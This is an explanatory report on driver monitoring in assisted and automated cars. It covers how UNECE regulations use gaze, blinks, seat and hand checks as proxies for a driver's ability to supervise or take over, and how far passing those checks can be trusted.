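# Driver monitoring requirements as real-time proxies for human control

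## Why cars monitor their drivers, and what counts as a proxy for control

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to classify the driver's state, and triggers a warning or an intervention when that state looks unsafe. Early systems detected tiredness. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, describes one that Volvo launched in 2007. It used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position between the lane markings, and alerted the driver when that position became erratic. Most newer systems point an infrared camera at the driver's face, and they are no longer used only to detect tiredness. Many cars now steer and brake for long stretches, and the international rules that permit this also require the car to keep checking that a human is ready to act.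 Blinks, gaze and hands on the wheel serve as proxies for whether a person has control of the vehicle, which no sensor measures directly.

The case for monitoring drivers applies even without automation. Police in Great Britain recorded distraction as a contributory factor in 6.4% of fatal collisions and fatigue in 3.3%. Deans and colleagues think both figures are almost certainly too low, because investigators struggle to establish either factor after a crash. Estimates for European collisions of all kinds range from 10 to 30% for distraction and 10 to 25% for fatigue. Automation adds a different difficulty, because the driver's attention still matters but the driver has much less to do.

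### Assisted and automated driving

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In assisted driving (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible. In automated driving (Level 3), the car does the whole driving task under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. From Level 4 upward, the system does not need a human to take over within its conditions of use.

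*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving, which it calls Driver Control Assistance Systems. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that dozens of countries apply. Such a system may hold the lane, change lanes or turn at a junction, but the driver remains responsible in every case, even for a manoeuvre the car starts on its own. The regulation also acknowledges that a system may not comply fully with every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up the shortfall. The safety argument therefore depends on the driver paying attention.

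At Level 3, control passes from the driver to the system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the Automated Lane Keeping System, which is "in primary control" of the vehicle once the driver has switched it on. The system must manage all situations, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time but need not watch the road, and may watch a film where local law allows. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, a request to resume driving. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car by performing a minimum risk manoeuvre.

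Regulation 157 establishes which party performs the driving task, but not who pays or faces charges after a crash, and it leaves the rules on driver behaviour to other bodies. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for instance, makes the driver a "user-in-charge". The driver also keeps some duties after the handover. According to Deans and colleagues, the manual for Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, leaves the driver responsible for a correctly adjusted seat, a fastened belt and a clear windscreen.

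At Level 2, the monitor has to determine whether the driver is supervising now, while at Level 3 it has to determine whether the driver could take over within seconds. A driver absorbed in email may well be able to do so.

### Why supervision lapses as the system improves

The introduction to Regulation 171 describes overreliance: "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it to work correctly every time. According to the introduction, supervision then declines, sometimes until the driver confuses assistance with full automation. UNECE presents this as a premise for the rules and gives no data to support it.

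The premise is still plausible. A driver whose car has handled the same commute for three months without a mistake has seen no sign that watching it was worth the effort. Each uneventful trip is some evidence that the system copes, so relaxing a little is a fairly reasonable response. But the same regulation warns that these systems may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, since they are not designed for every situation. The driver must then handle rare situations that come without warning, after long stretches in which watching the car had made no difference.

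Instruction can only partly address this. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to supply educational material, and its drafters ask them to avoid marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading. The drafters admit that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material, so the car also has to monitor the driver while it is moving.

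Automation also removes some of the evidence that older monitors relied on. Steering-based systems detect fatigue from the pattern of a driver's small corrections at the wheel, including the patterns typical of microsleeps. At Level 2, the car makes those corrections. Prendez and colleagues therefore judged steering input unsuitable as a sign of drowsiness in such cars in their 2024 technology review for the US road safety agency NHTSA, which Deans and colleagues summarise. Because drivers of these cars are more likely to doze off and there is less evidence when they do, manufacturers have had to monitor the driver's body instead.

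### The monitoring loop: sense, classify, warn, intervene

Every driver monitoring system repeats the same loop many times in a journey. It takes a reading, sorts it into a category such as "attentive" or "drowsy", warns the driver if the category is bad, and intervenes if the warning has no effect.

The cheapest way to check for a driver's hands is to measure torque, the slight twisting force that a resting hand puts on the steering wheel. Early Level 2 systems relied on it. The alternative is a capacitive rim, which responds to the touch of skin much as a phone screen does, so the driver doesn't have to tug at the wheel. Both methods check only for hands, and drivers have fooled some of these systems by hanging weights on the wheel.

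A camera supplies more information about the driver. It sits on the steering column, in the instrument cluster or on the dashboard, and lights the face with infrared so that it works in the dark. Software uses the image to estimate where the driver is looking, the position of the head, how far the eyelids have closed and how often the driver blinks. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which both allow hands-free driving at Level 2 on mapped main roads, use head position and gaze to check attention. Sunglasses, hats, facial hair, an unusual posture, skin colour and narrow eye openings can degrade the estimate, though suppliers told Deans and colleagues that performance had improved greatly in the previous two to three years. Drive Pilot will not engage unless its camera finds the driver's head and both eyes, so drivers cannot use it while wearing very dark or polarising glasses.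 Researchers also study brain and heart signals, which can reveal drowsiness earlier, but few drivers would accept wearing electrodes on their heads.

Classification turns a stream of estimates into a judgment about the driver, and it always involves a choice about timing. Looking away for a quarter of a second is normal driving, but looking away for several seconds is not, nor is a run of short glances to the same spot, which engineers call visual attention time sharing and associate with phone use. Some systems use a simple rule. The RVS-350, an aftermarket unit, sounds an alarm when the eyes have stayed closed for more than two seconds, and it allows four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving a good deal just before. Its specification also excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows or rough scars around the eyebrows. Mercedes-Benz's Attention Assist of 2009 was far more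 complex, combining steering movements with more than 70 other parameters, including crosswind and road smoothness. Current camera systems use machine learning to classify the image, so their specification sheets can't show the rule in the same way.

Warnings usually start gently. A coffee cup icon lights up on the dashboard, followed by a sound and then perhaps a vibration in the seat. Drive Pilot tightens the seat belt if the driver ignores the first request to take over, which is one reason the belt must be on.

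What the car does next depends on its level of automation. Under Regulation 171, an assisted car must come to a complete stop if the driver neither responds to the warnings nor takes the necessary action. Under Regulation 157, the automated car, which was already driving itself, carries out its minimum risk manoeuvre. In both cases the car acts alone because the monitoring has led it to treat the driver as absent.

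### Legal approval, voluntary ratings and the order of the rules

Two kinds of institution decide what such a loop must achieve. Type approval, the first, is a legal condition of sale. A manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle to a national authority, a technical service runs tests, and the authority approves the whole vehicle type if it meets the regulation. For assisted driving, the assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documentation, tests on track and public road, and monitoring of the cars once customers have them. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports a recent case in which, under Regulation 171, the German authority approved a system that supports the driver along a whole navigation route, including city junctions and traffic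 lights. The system is still Level 2, and the driver remains responsible.

Euro NCAP, by contrast, is a consumer information programme, and its ratings don't determine whether a car can be sold. It publishes a score for each car it tests, and a maker with a poor score loses only reputation and perhaps customers. That pressure seems to work, since the suppliers in the British review credited both the law and the ratings for recent improvements in cameras. Euro NCAP introduced updated protocols in January 2026. Deans and colleagues caution that manufacturers currently base their approach to driver monitoring on EU law and Euro NCAP, both of which aim to support safe driving in conventional vehicles. Neither was designed to assess whether a Level 3 driver is available.

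The UN rules came in stages, each shifting a little of the driving task from the driver to the car. The oldest, Regulation 79, covers steering equipment. Its 03 series of amendments permits certain automatically commanded steering functions and sets separate requirements for each use, so it could not accommodate functions its drafters had not foreseen.

Regulation 157, the first step to automated driving, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It originally capped speed at 60 km/h, which in effect limited automated driving to traffic jams on motorways. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h, still only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

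Regulation 171 followed on 22 September 2024 and again covered assisted driving. It replaced the use-by-use approach with general requirements for any assistance feature, which allowed systems that Regulation 79 could not accommodate. As a condition, the car must continuously evaluate the driver's involvement by checking whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both.

Regulation 183 covers driver distraction in cars with or without automation. The World Forum's administrative committee adopted it in March 2026 by 35 votes to none, together with Regulation 182 on drowsiness. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) says the rule applies to systems that detect prolonged distraction of the driver's visual focus and issue a warning. In June, GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gave 20 October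 2026 as the expected date of entry into force. Regulation 183 builds on a European Union rule. The EU rule has required a distraction warning system in every new passenger car and van since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

The newest text is Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, including those in cars with no driver. It requires manufacturers to make a documented safety case for their system. The World Forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet law. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

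### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Very few manufacturers have used the permission Regulation 157 gives. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval at the end of 2021. In 2025, Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* listed three manufacturers with Level 3 production models on the road, all with limited availability: Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda.

Two of the three makers have since withdrawn their Level 3 systems. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW dropped its Personal Pilot L3 with the revised 7 Series of April 2026, after Mercedes-Benz had dropped its own system with the revised S-Class. The BMW option cost €6,000 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. S&P Global (2026) adds that the technology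 worked only in good weather and regularly switched itself off. In February 2026 those two makers were the only ones offering Level 3 on the German market, so their withdrawal appears to have left no Level 3 systems on offer there. In November, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* still described both as having left Level 3 "for now".

China is moving the other way, but most of the activity there is testing. The government granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 vehicles in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027. BYD has only just obtained a permit to test at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). The final text of China's first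 mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026, became public around the start of September (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

For now, Level 2 systems dominate commercially. They do more and more of the driving, but a human must still supervise all of it. A weak check on supervision matters most in this arrangement, because the law does not relieve drivers of responsibility when their attention lapses.

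### Meaningful human control

The standard for judging these checks, meaningful human control, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners feared that machines would cause harm for which no person could answer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase a philosophical account and suggested extending it to self-driving cars. The account has, roughly, two conditions, neither of which mentions hands, eyes or eyelids. The tracking condition requires the whole human-machine system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to a human who understood the system and their own responsibility for it, so that someone can rightly be held responsible.

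### Precondition, proxy and measure

A check on the driver can relate to control in three ways, and people who discuss driver monitoring often slide from one to another.

A precondition is something that must hold for control to exist but does not show that it exists. Being awake is a precondition, because a sleeping driver cannot supervise the car, but an awake driver may still be thinking about something else. Researchers can test whether a check tracks a precondition by looking for cases in which the driver clearly had control although the check failed. One well-documented kind of case is enough to refute the claim that it does. Having hands on the wheel fails this test as a precondition of supervision in general, because regulators in several countries allow hands-free Level 2 driving on the view that a driver can supervise with the eyes. It may still be a precondition of something narrower,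 such as steering around an obstacle within half a second.

A proxy is a reading used in place of something that is not observed, and it is useful only to the extent that the two are correlated. Counterexamples weaken a proxy but do not refute it, because its value depends on how often the check passes when the driver is supervising compared with how often it passes when the driver is not. Measuring this requires an independent way to tell what the driver was doing, such as a surprise event on a test track that only a supervising driver would handle well. The comparison must also hold outside the laboratory, across different faces and lighting conditions, and among drivers who want to defeat the check. Such evidence is scarce. Deans and colleagues surveyed aftermarket monitors and found no independent performance data for any of them.

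A measure is a reading of the quantity itself, with a known error, and it rises and falls with that quantity over its whole range. A torque sensor is an excellent measure of torque, and people dispute its output only when someone offers it as a measure of supervision. To show that a check measures control, one would need an agreed way of scoring control by other means, and the two would have to agree closely, even in hard cases. UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 already rules this out for part of supervision. It notes that a driver monitoring system detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot at present directly assess cognitive disengagement, the state of a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

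Some monitors measure a proxy for a precondition of control. A driver must be awake to be in control, for example, and the car infers wakefulness from the driver's eyelids. Passing that check is therefore indirect evidence of one necessary condition. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* also describes its philosophical conditions, tracking and tracing, as "necessary conditions", so even a monitor that could verify both would not prove control from those alone.

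### What a pass tells: an invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver supervises properly in 900 of 1,000 moments of assisted driving. A monitoring check passes 95% of those moments and 60% of the 100 unsupervised ones, perhaps because a daydreaming driver often keeps their eyes on the road.

| | Check passes | Check raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervises | 855 | 45 | 900 |
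| Driver does not supervise | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Without the check, one could be 90% confident that the driver was supervising at a random moment. A pass raises that to 93.4%, because 855 of the 915 passes come from a supervising driver. Of the 85 alarms, 45 are false.

The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that the driver is supervising start at 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.58, which raises them to 14.25 to 1. If the two rates were equal, a pass would carry no information, no matter how reliably attentive drivers passed. An alarm carries more information than a pass because it multiplies the odds that the driver is *not* supervising by 0.40 divided by 0.05, or 8, which raises that probability from 10% to 47%. This particular check is therefore fairly useful for detecting bad supervision,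 despite its false alarms, but a mediocre guide to good supervision.

If the check were a strict precondition for supervision, every supervised moment would pass. The false alarms would vanish and all 40 remaining alarms would be genuine, but confidence after a pass that the driver is supervising would be only 93.75%. Lowering the pass rate for unsupervised moments does far more. If that rate were 10% instead of 60%, with the supervised pass rate back at 95%, confidence after a pass would be 98.8%. That confidence therefore depends mainly on how often drivers pass when they are not supervising, which a test with attentive volunteers cannot measure.

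Repeating the check helps less than it seems to, because successive readings of one driver are hardly independent. Someone who passes while daydreaming will probably still be daydreaming a second later, and pass again. Confidence after two passes is therefore lower than the roughly 95.8% that independent readings would give.

Confidence after a pass also depends on how often drivers supervise in the first place. Drivers may grow used to a very good system and supervise less, as Regulation 171 anticipates. If they supervise in only 600 of the 1,000 moments, the same check with the same two pass rates passes 810 moments, of which 240 are unsupervised. A pass then gives 70.4% confidence that the driver is supervising.

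## Availability: the test for a driver who may look away

Regulation 157 allows the driver of a Level 3 car to stop watching the road, but not to fall asleep or climb into the back seat. The driver must remain available, which means being in position and able to respond to a request to take over. An available driver does not have to be attentive. The regulation defines attentiveness separately, in terms of where the driver is looking or facing, and it matters mainly when the driver takes control back.

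### Presence and availability

Paragraph 6.1 of the United Nations text first covers whether the driver is present. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the system must issue a transition demand. A seat pressure sensor and a buckle switch can detect these events, which is probably why the limit is so short.

A sleeping driver would pass that check, so the paragraph adds a test of availability. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each indicated availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movement, and input to a control that only the driver uses, but manufacturers may choose others. The control input is presumably minor, such as pressing a button on the steering wheel, because under paragraph 6.3 firmly pressing the brake or accelerator,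 or using the indicator, starts a transition demand.

The driver therefore counts as unavailable unless the system has positive evidence otherwise. If dark glasses hide the eyes and leave fewer than two criteria to monitor, the warning must start immediately, without the 30-second wait. Both criteria must also have been met within the last 30 seconds. If a system monitors only blinks and head movements, a driver who blinks normally but holds their head still for 30 seconds becomes unavailable.

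The driver must pass the same test before switching the system on, and conditions on the road, the weather and the state of the system must also be met. If one of these conditions is no longer met during the drive, the system must normally issue a transition demand.

Requiring two criteria guards against a single misreading, but how well depends on which two are used. Blinking and eye closure are both read from the eyelids, probably by the same camera, so whatever distorts one reading may distort the other. A head movement and a button press would give more independent evidence, though few drivers would tolerate pressing a button every half minute. With the interval at its 30-second maximum, a driver who nods off for 20 seconds and then stirs might not trigger even a warning. But the regulation lets the system treat the driver as unavailable at any time, so a manufacturer whose camera detects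 closed eyes can make the car react much sooner.

### From the first warning to a stopped car

When the driver becomes unavailable, the system must give a distinctive warning until the driver responds appropriately or a transition demand begins. The demand must begin once the warning has lasted 15 seconds. A driver who wakes up during the warning can therefore end it and carry on as before. Under paragraph 5.4, the transition demand stops only when the driver deactivates the system or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts, so signs of alertness such as blinking do not end it.

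Most transition demands on an ordinary trip would presumably be unrelated to the driver's state. The system must also issue one when the car approaches the end of the stretch the system can handle, such as a motorway exit, early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. It must issue one as soon as it detects an event it could not have known about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The same applies to failures that affect its ability to meet the regulation.

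Whatever its cause, the demand consists of a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the display shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Films and other entertainment on the car's own displays must stop. The system must also operate anything the driver needs to take over, such as the wipers, the demister and the lights. Within four seconds the demand must escalate and, unless the car is stationary, include a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the minimum risk manoeuvre starts no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. If the vehicle or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

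The table gives the slowest sequence the regulation permits when a driver shows every sign of availability at one moment and none afterwards.

| Time since the last sign of availability | Event | Distance covered at a steady 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The driver becomes unavailable and the warning starts | 1.08 km |
| 45 s | Latest start of the transition demand | 1.63 km |
| 49 s | Latest escalation of the demand | 1.77 km |
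| 55 s | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre after that demand | 1.99 km |

The first three times are upper limits, and a cautious manufacturer can shorten all of them. The last is a lower limit that depends on the others. If the demand starts at 45 seconds, the manoeuvre cannot begin before 55 seconds unless there is a severe failure. Paragraph 5.4 sets no general deadline for starting the manoeuvre. The distances after 45 seconds are also upper limits for a car travelling at 130 km/h or less, because the system may slow down during the transition.

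A car can thus travel about 1.6 km with an unconscious person in the driver's seat before it issues a transition demand. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h, the distance is 750 metres. These distances are less alarming than they would be in assisted driving because the system is driving throughout. It keeps the car in its lane, maintains its distance and brakes for obstacles during the 30 seconds of silence, the warning, the transition demand and the manoeuvre. The delay still matters because faster detection would give the car more time to choose where to stop. If it reaches roadworks 20 seconds after its driver has passed out, it issues a demand that nobody can answer, and ten seconds or more later it has to begin stopping on a motorway.

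Paragraph 5.5 governs the stop. The system switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, steady braking at that rate takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. The car must stop in the place that minimises risk under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while other systems may have to stop in their own lane. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car is stationary, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine next starts.

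An empty seat sets off the same sequence much earlier. The demand starts just over one second after the driver gets up, and the manoeuvre can begin about ten seconds later.

### How the driver takes the car back

The system checks for attentiveness at the handover. During a transition demand or a minimum risk manoeuvre, a driver who takes hold of the steering wheel in response ends automation only if the system also confirms that they are attentive. It does so if their gaze is primarily on the road ahead, if their gaze is on the rear-view mirrors, or if their head movement is primarily towards the driving task. A driver who grips the wheel while still reading a message does not meet this condition, so the car continues to drive itself.

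The extra check is there because the driver has to take over nearly all of the driving immediately when automated driving ends. The car may not switch to an assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, though the regulation allows some corrective steering that fades out gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

Under a separate rule, a driver who holds the wheel and turns it with enough force for long enough overrides and deactivates the system, whether or not a transition demand is in progress. The rule does not strictly require a finding that the driver is attentive, but the required force and duration must vary with factors that include the attentiveness criteria. A manufacturer could, for instance, require a firmer pull from a driver who is looking down than from one who is looking ahead. Braking or accelerating while holding the wheel also deactivates the system if the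 input is strong enough to override it. Braking without holding the wheel only starts a transition demand.

Drivers can also use the off switch, which must be designed to prevent accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The manufacturer has to ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when using the switch, either by placing it on the steering wheel or by having the system confirm that the driver is holding the wheel.

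These separate routes reflect a tradeoff between the risk of blocking necessary steering and the risk of allowing dangerous steering. A driver who looks up and sees a pedestrian that the system has missed needs to be able to steer at once, without waiting for software to check where they are looking, but a startled driver who wrenches the wheel may cause a crash that the system would have avoided. Under the regulation, the driver's input takes priority, but the system may weaken or suppress that input when it creates an imminent risk of collision.

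### A driver absorbed in a film

A driver might spend 40 minutes watching a film on the car's centre display at 120 km/h. If they stay awake and belted, blink every few seconds and sometimes shift in the seat, they pass the presence and availability checks the whole time. They are not attentive, because their eyes are directed at the screen, and so is their head unless the manufacturer has defined head direction very loosely. They may not know that a lorry has pulled in ahead or that it has started to rain. None of this breaches Regulation 157, because the system is responsible for responding to both.

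Then the lane markings disappear at roadworks and the system issues a transition demand. The film stops, and the driver looks up, takes the wheel and faces the road. Once the system confirms that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, it can switch itself off, perhaps three seconds after the demand began. The regulation does not specify how long the driver must have been looking at the road, so the handover could be complete before the driver has worked out which lane is closing. Researchers have studied how long that takes in takeover experiments. If the film had been playing on the driver's own phone, it would not have stopped, because the rule on suspending entertainment covers only the car's displays.

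Availability is a weaker notion than attentiveness because a driver can pass the test with no idea what the traffic is doing. Its criteria are bodily signs from the last half minute, whereas attentiveness concerns whether the driver is watching the road now. However, passing the attentiveness test does not guarantee passing the others, since a driver who watches the road intently with the belt undone is attentive but fails the presence check.

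Passing the availability check is decent evidence that a driver watching a film is awake, but the check is only a proxy for the ability to respond. It can fail a driver who is able to respond but is sitting very still in dark glasses, and it can pass a driver in the early stages of a stroke who is still blinking and moving. It also does not measure whether the driver would stop watching when asked.

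### Evidence for the criteria

The regulation leaves much of the test's content to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must justify, with documented evidence, how many criteria it uses (at least two), how it combines them, and over what interval (at most 30 seconds). It must declare how the system confirms attentiveness, and it may replace the three listed findings with others that are equally safe. It must also justify the steering force and duration that count as an override. The technical service assesses all of this when it audits the system's safety.

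Paragraph 6.1 requires the manufacturer to show, to the satisfaction of that service, that the car can detect an available driver. The paragraph sets no minimum share of sleeping drivers that the system must catch and no maximum rate of false warnings. Two approved cars can therefore apply rather different tests of availability, and how far either car's finding that a driver is available can be trusted depends on the evidence its assessors accepted.

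The European Commission wanted requirements and test procedures for availability monitoring in Level 3 and Level 4 cars. *General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study by the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) for the Commission, says that TRL had concluded in an interim report that nobody could yet draft them. Cameras could already observe the driver's eyes, face and head, but manufacturers were still developing the software to judge readiness from those images. Few systems were on the market, and experts disagreed about which states a monitor should detect and which were acceptable while the car was driving itself.

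Some of the obstacles were technical. TRL found that existing systems could not continuously and reliably monitor drowsiness, cognitive attention or engagement in secondary tasks (anything the driver does besides driving). The drowsiness finding poses a problem for Regulation 157, where blinking and eye closure are useful mainly as signs that the driver is awake. The regulation had entered into force two months before the study appeared. TRL's findings are more than five years old, and suppliers report that cameras have improved since, but cognitive attention still cannot be measured directly.

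Huysamen and colleagues went on to propose as many requirements as they could. Their standard was a driver who is "available, ready, willing and able" to take back control, and they wanted the system to monitor five things: presence, wakefulness, attentiveness, secondary tasks and sudden sickness. Regulation 157 covers these unevenly. It checks presence directly and wakefulness through whichever criteria the manufacturer selects, but requires attentiveness only at the handover. Sudden sickness is detected if it stops the driver from blinking or moving. The availability test has no criterion for secondary tasks.

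That last omission affects how much warning the driver needs. Based on a review of takeover research, TRL proposed a transition phase of at least 10 seconds, or 15 seconds if the driver may use a handheld device, and marked both numbers as provisional. Regulation 157 sets the same ten-second minimum whether the driver is staring out of the window or typing on a laptop. TRL also wanted the car to keep monitoring and supporting the driver after the handover until they had regained awareness of the situation and full control. Regulation 157 permits steering support to fade out gradually but does not require it.

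Automated driving tends to make drivers drowsy because they have little to do, and TRL found that a secondary task may counteract this. A film might therefore keep a driver awake, and so available, while making them less attentive to the road. TRL also pointed out that a camera can monitor drowsiness continuously only while the driver's eyes are in its field of view. A driver who is allowed to look away from the road could still set off a warning by holding a book low in the lap, where reading it could hide their eyes from the camera.

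### The fallback user in Regulation 185

If Regulation 185, the general regulation on automated driving, becomes law, it could apply to the same motorway systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment that would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it is already approved under the new regulation. A manufacturer could then choose between two sets of rules about the human in the driver's seat.

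The new regulation calls that human the fallback user. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the website NewlyPossible, defines the fallback user as a person inside the vehicle whose role is to take over driving after the system responds to a problem. Someone working remotely cannot fill the role, although SAE's terminology allows for remote fallback. A person counts as the driver only while performing at least part of the driving task. The fallback user must be correctly seated and able to take over, and must be touching the steering control before the system finishes deactivating.

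This resembles Regulation 157 fairly closely. Both require a seated and capable person while the system drives, then a hand on the wheel before it stops driving. The new regulation also has a counterpart to attentiveness, since the user must be "suitably engaged" before the handover is complete. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), one condition concerns gaze directed to "the" driving task relevant area. The singular could cause trouble for a driver who is properly checking a mirror, which Regulation 157 expressly accepts.

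The two regulations differ more in how a manufacturer shows compliance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that at a March 2026 session, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. Regulation 157 already takes a similar approach to the choice of availability criteria, but within fixed limits of 30, 15, 4 and 10 seconds. Much will depend on what evidence authorities accept under the new regulation. Guidance on that is still in draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

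Some of the parties already want to change the handover provisions. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, proposed a set of amendments (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One would let deactivation begin only if the system can assess the user as available to become the driver, by the standard that applies to fallback users. They worry that the current text could seem to require the system to start a handover whenever a user asks.

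The amendment covers only features that the drafters call ADSF-2. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that these features never depend on a fallback user when something goes wrong, though a human may well be in the car. That person has had no duty to remain ready, and might have slept for an hour before pressing the button to drive. A Level 3 driver under Regulation 157 has been subject to the availability test all along, so the system has recently checked them by the time they ask to take over.

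Other amendments in the set would bring the new regulation closer to Regulation 157. They would require warnings to escalate if the user is not re-engaging as expected after the system starts a handover. Activities that the car provides or enables and that are allowed only during automated driving would have to stop when the handover begins. If the user was still not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the system would have to abandon the handover and bring the car to a safer condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the system could instead go back to driving.

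The group also wants to redefine "suitably engaged". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new definition would let the user look at any of several relevant areas, and would require them to be physically positioned to operate the controls instead of requiring contact with the steering wheel. The user would also need to have demonstrated an appropriate response to the transition of control. That would be stronger evidence than eye direction alone, since a person can face the road without realizing that the car is about to hand over control.

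Requiring a driver to be available before a handover begins changes the consequences of a monitoring error. Under Regulation 157, a system that wrongly finds an alert driver unavailable issues a warning and perhaps a transition demand, which the driver can answer by taking the wheel. Under the October amendment, the same error could prevent a competent person from taking over, at least until the monitor corrected itself. A car with an ADSF-2 feature could still drive or stop safely without that person, so the proposers can reasonably accept this risk to keep a half-awake person from taking the wheel. The risk would be harder to justify in a car that relied on its user as a fallback.

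## Hands on the steering wheel

The older UN rules for assisted driving expected drivers to keep a hand on the wheel all the time, whereas a Level 3 driver needs one there mainly when taking back control. Whenever a lane keeping system is active above 10 km/h, Regulation 79 requires it to detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver lets go, the dashboard must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel within 15 seconds. Within 30 seconds of letting go, part of the picture must turn red and a sound must start. If the driver still does not hold the wheel, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound a different alarm.

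A driver could therefore ride hands-free for a minute, or about 2.2 km at 130 km/h, before the assistance ended. The car would then stop steering, which is an odd response to a driver who may have fainted. The rule for assisted lane changes is stricter. The car must warn the driver within three seconds of the start of the procedure if their hands are off the wheel, and it must cancel the lane change if they are still off when the manoeuvre is due to begin.

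A driver whose hand is already on the wheel doesn't have to reach for it in an emergency. Regulation 79 limits the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, so an ordinary pull is enough. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) give the time saved as the reason Audi, BMW, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo relied on hand detection in their Level 2 cars. They also suggest that holding the wheel may keep drivers mentally involved, and so more likely to respond at all, because the brain couples movement with memory. Unlike the mechanical benefit, which is nearly self-evident, this mental benefit needs to be tested by experiment.

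### Torque and touch

Regulation 79 lets the manufacturer choose how to detect whether the driver is holding the steering wheel, provided it explains the method to the technical service. The two common methods, torque sensing and touch sensing, produce different errors.

On a straight road, a relaxed driver applies hardly any torque to the wheel, and two hands pulling down evenly on either side cancel each other out. A torque sensor can therefore miss a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road, triggering a false warning. Drivers who get these warnings learn to give the wheel a small tug, which the sensor detects but which isn't a response to traffic.

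A touch-sensitive rim avoids most of these false warnings, but it may still miss a hand in a thick glove, and it does not distinguish a resting fingertip from a firm grip. Either type of sensor can register contact when nobody is supervising the car.

Torque shows how hard the driver is steering, which touch does not, but more force does not mean more control, because a high torque reading may come from a driver who is fighting the system. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake on a simulated two-way road in a car whose steering automation sometimes failed without warning. The more a driver's steering forces conflicted with the car's, the less the driver tended to feel that the car understood them.

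A camera can locate a hand that has left the wheel and show what it is doing, which neither sensor can do. *HandyNet* (2018) describes a neural network that finds the driver's hands in depth images, measures how far each is from the wheel and identifies any object it is holding. If a driver had one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other, a touch sensor would detect only the hand on the wheel, while a camera system of this kind would also detect the phone.

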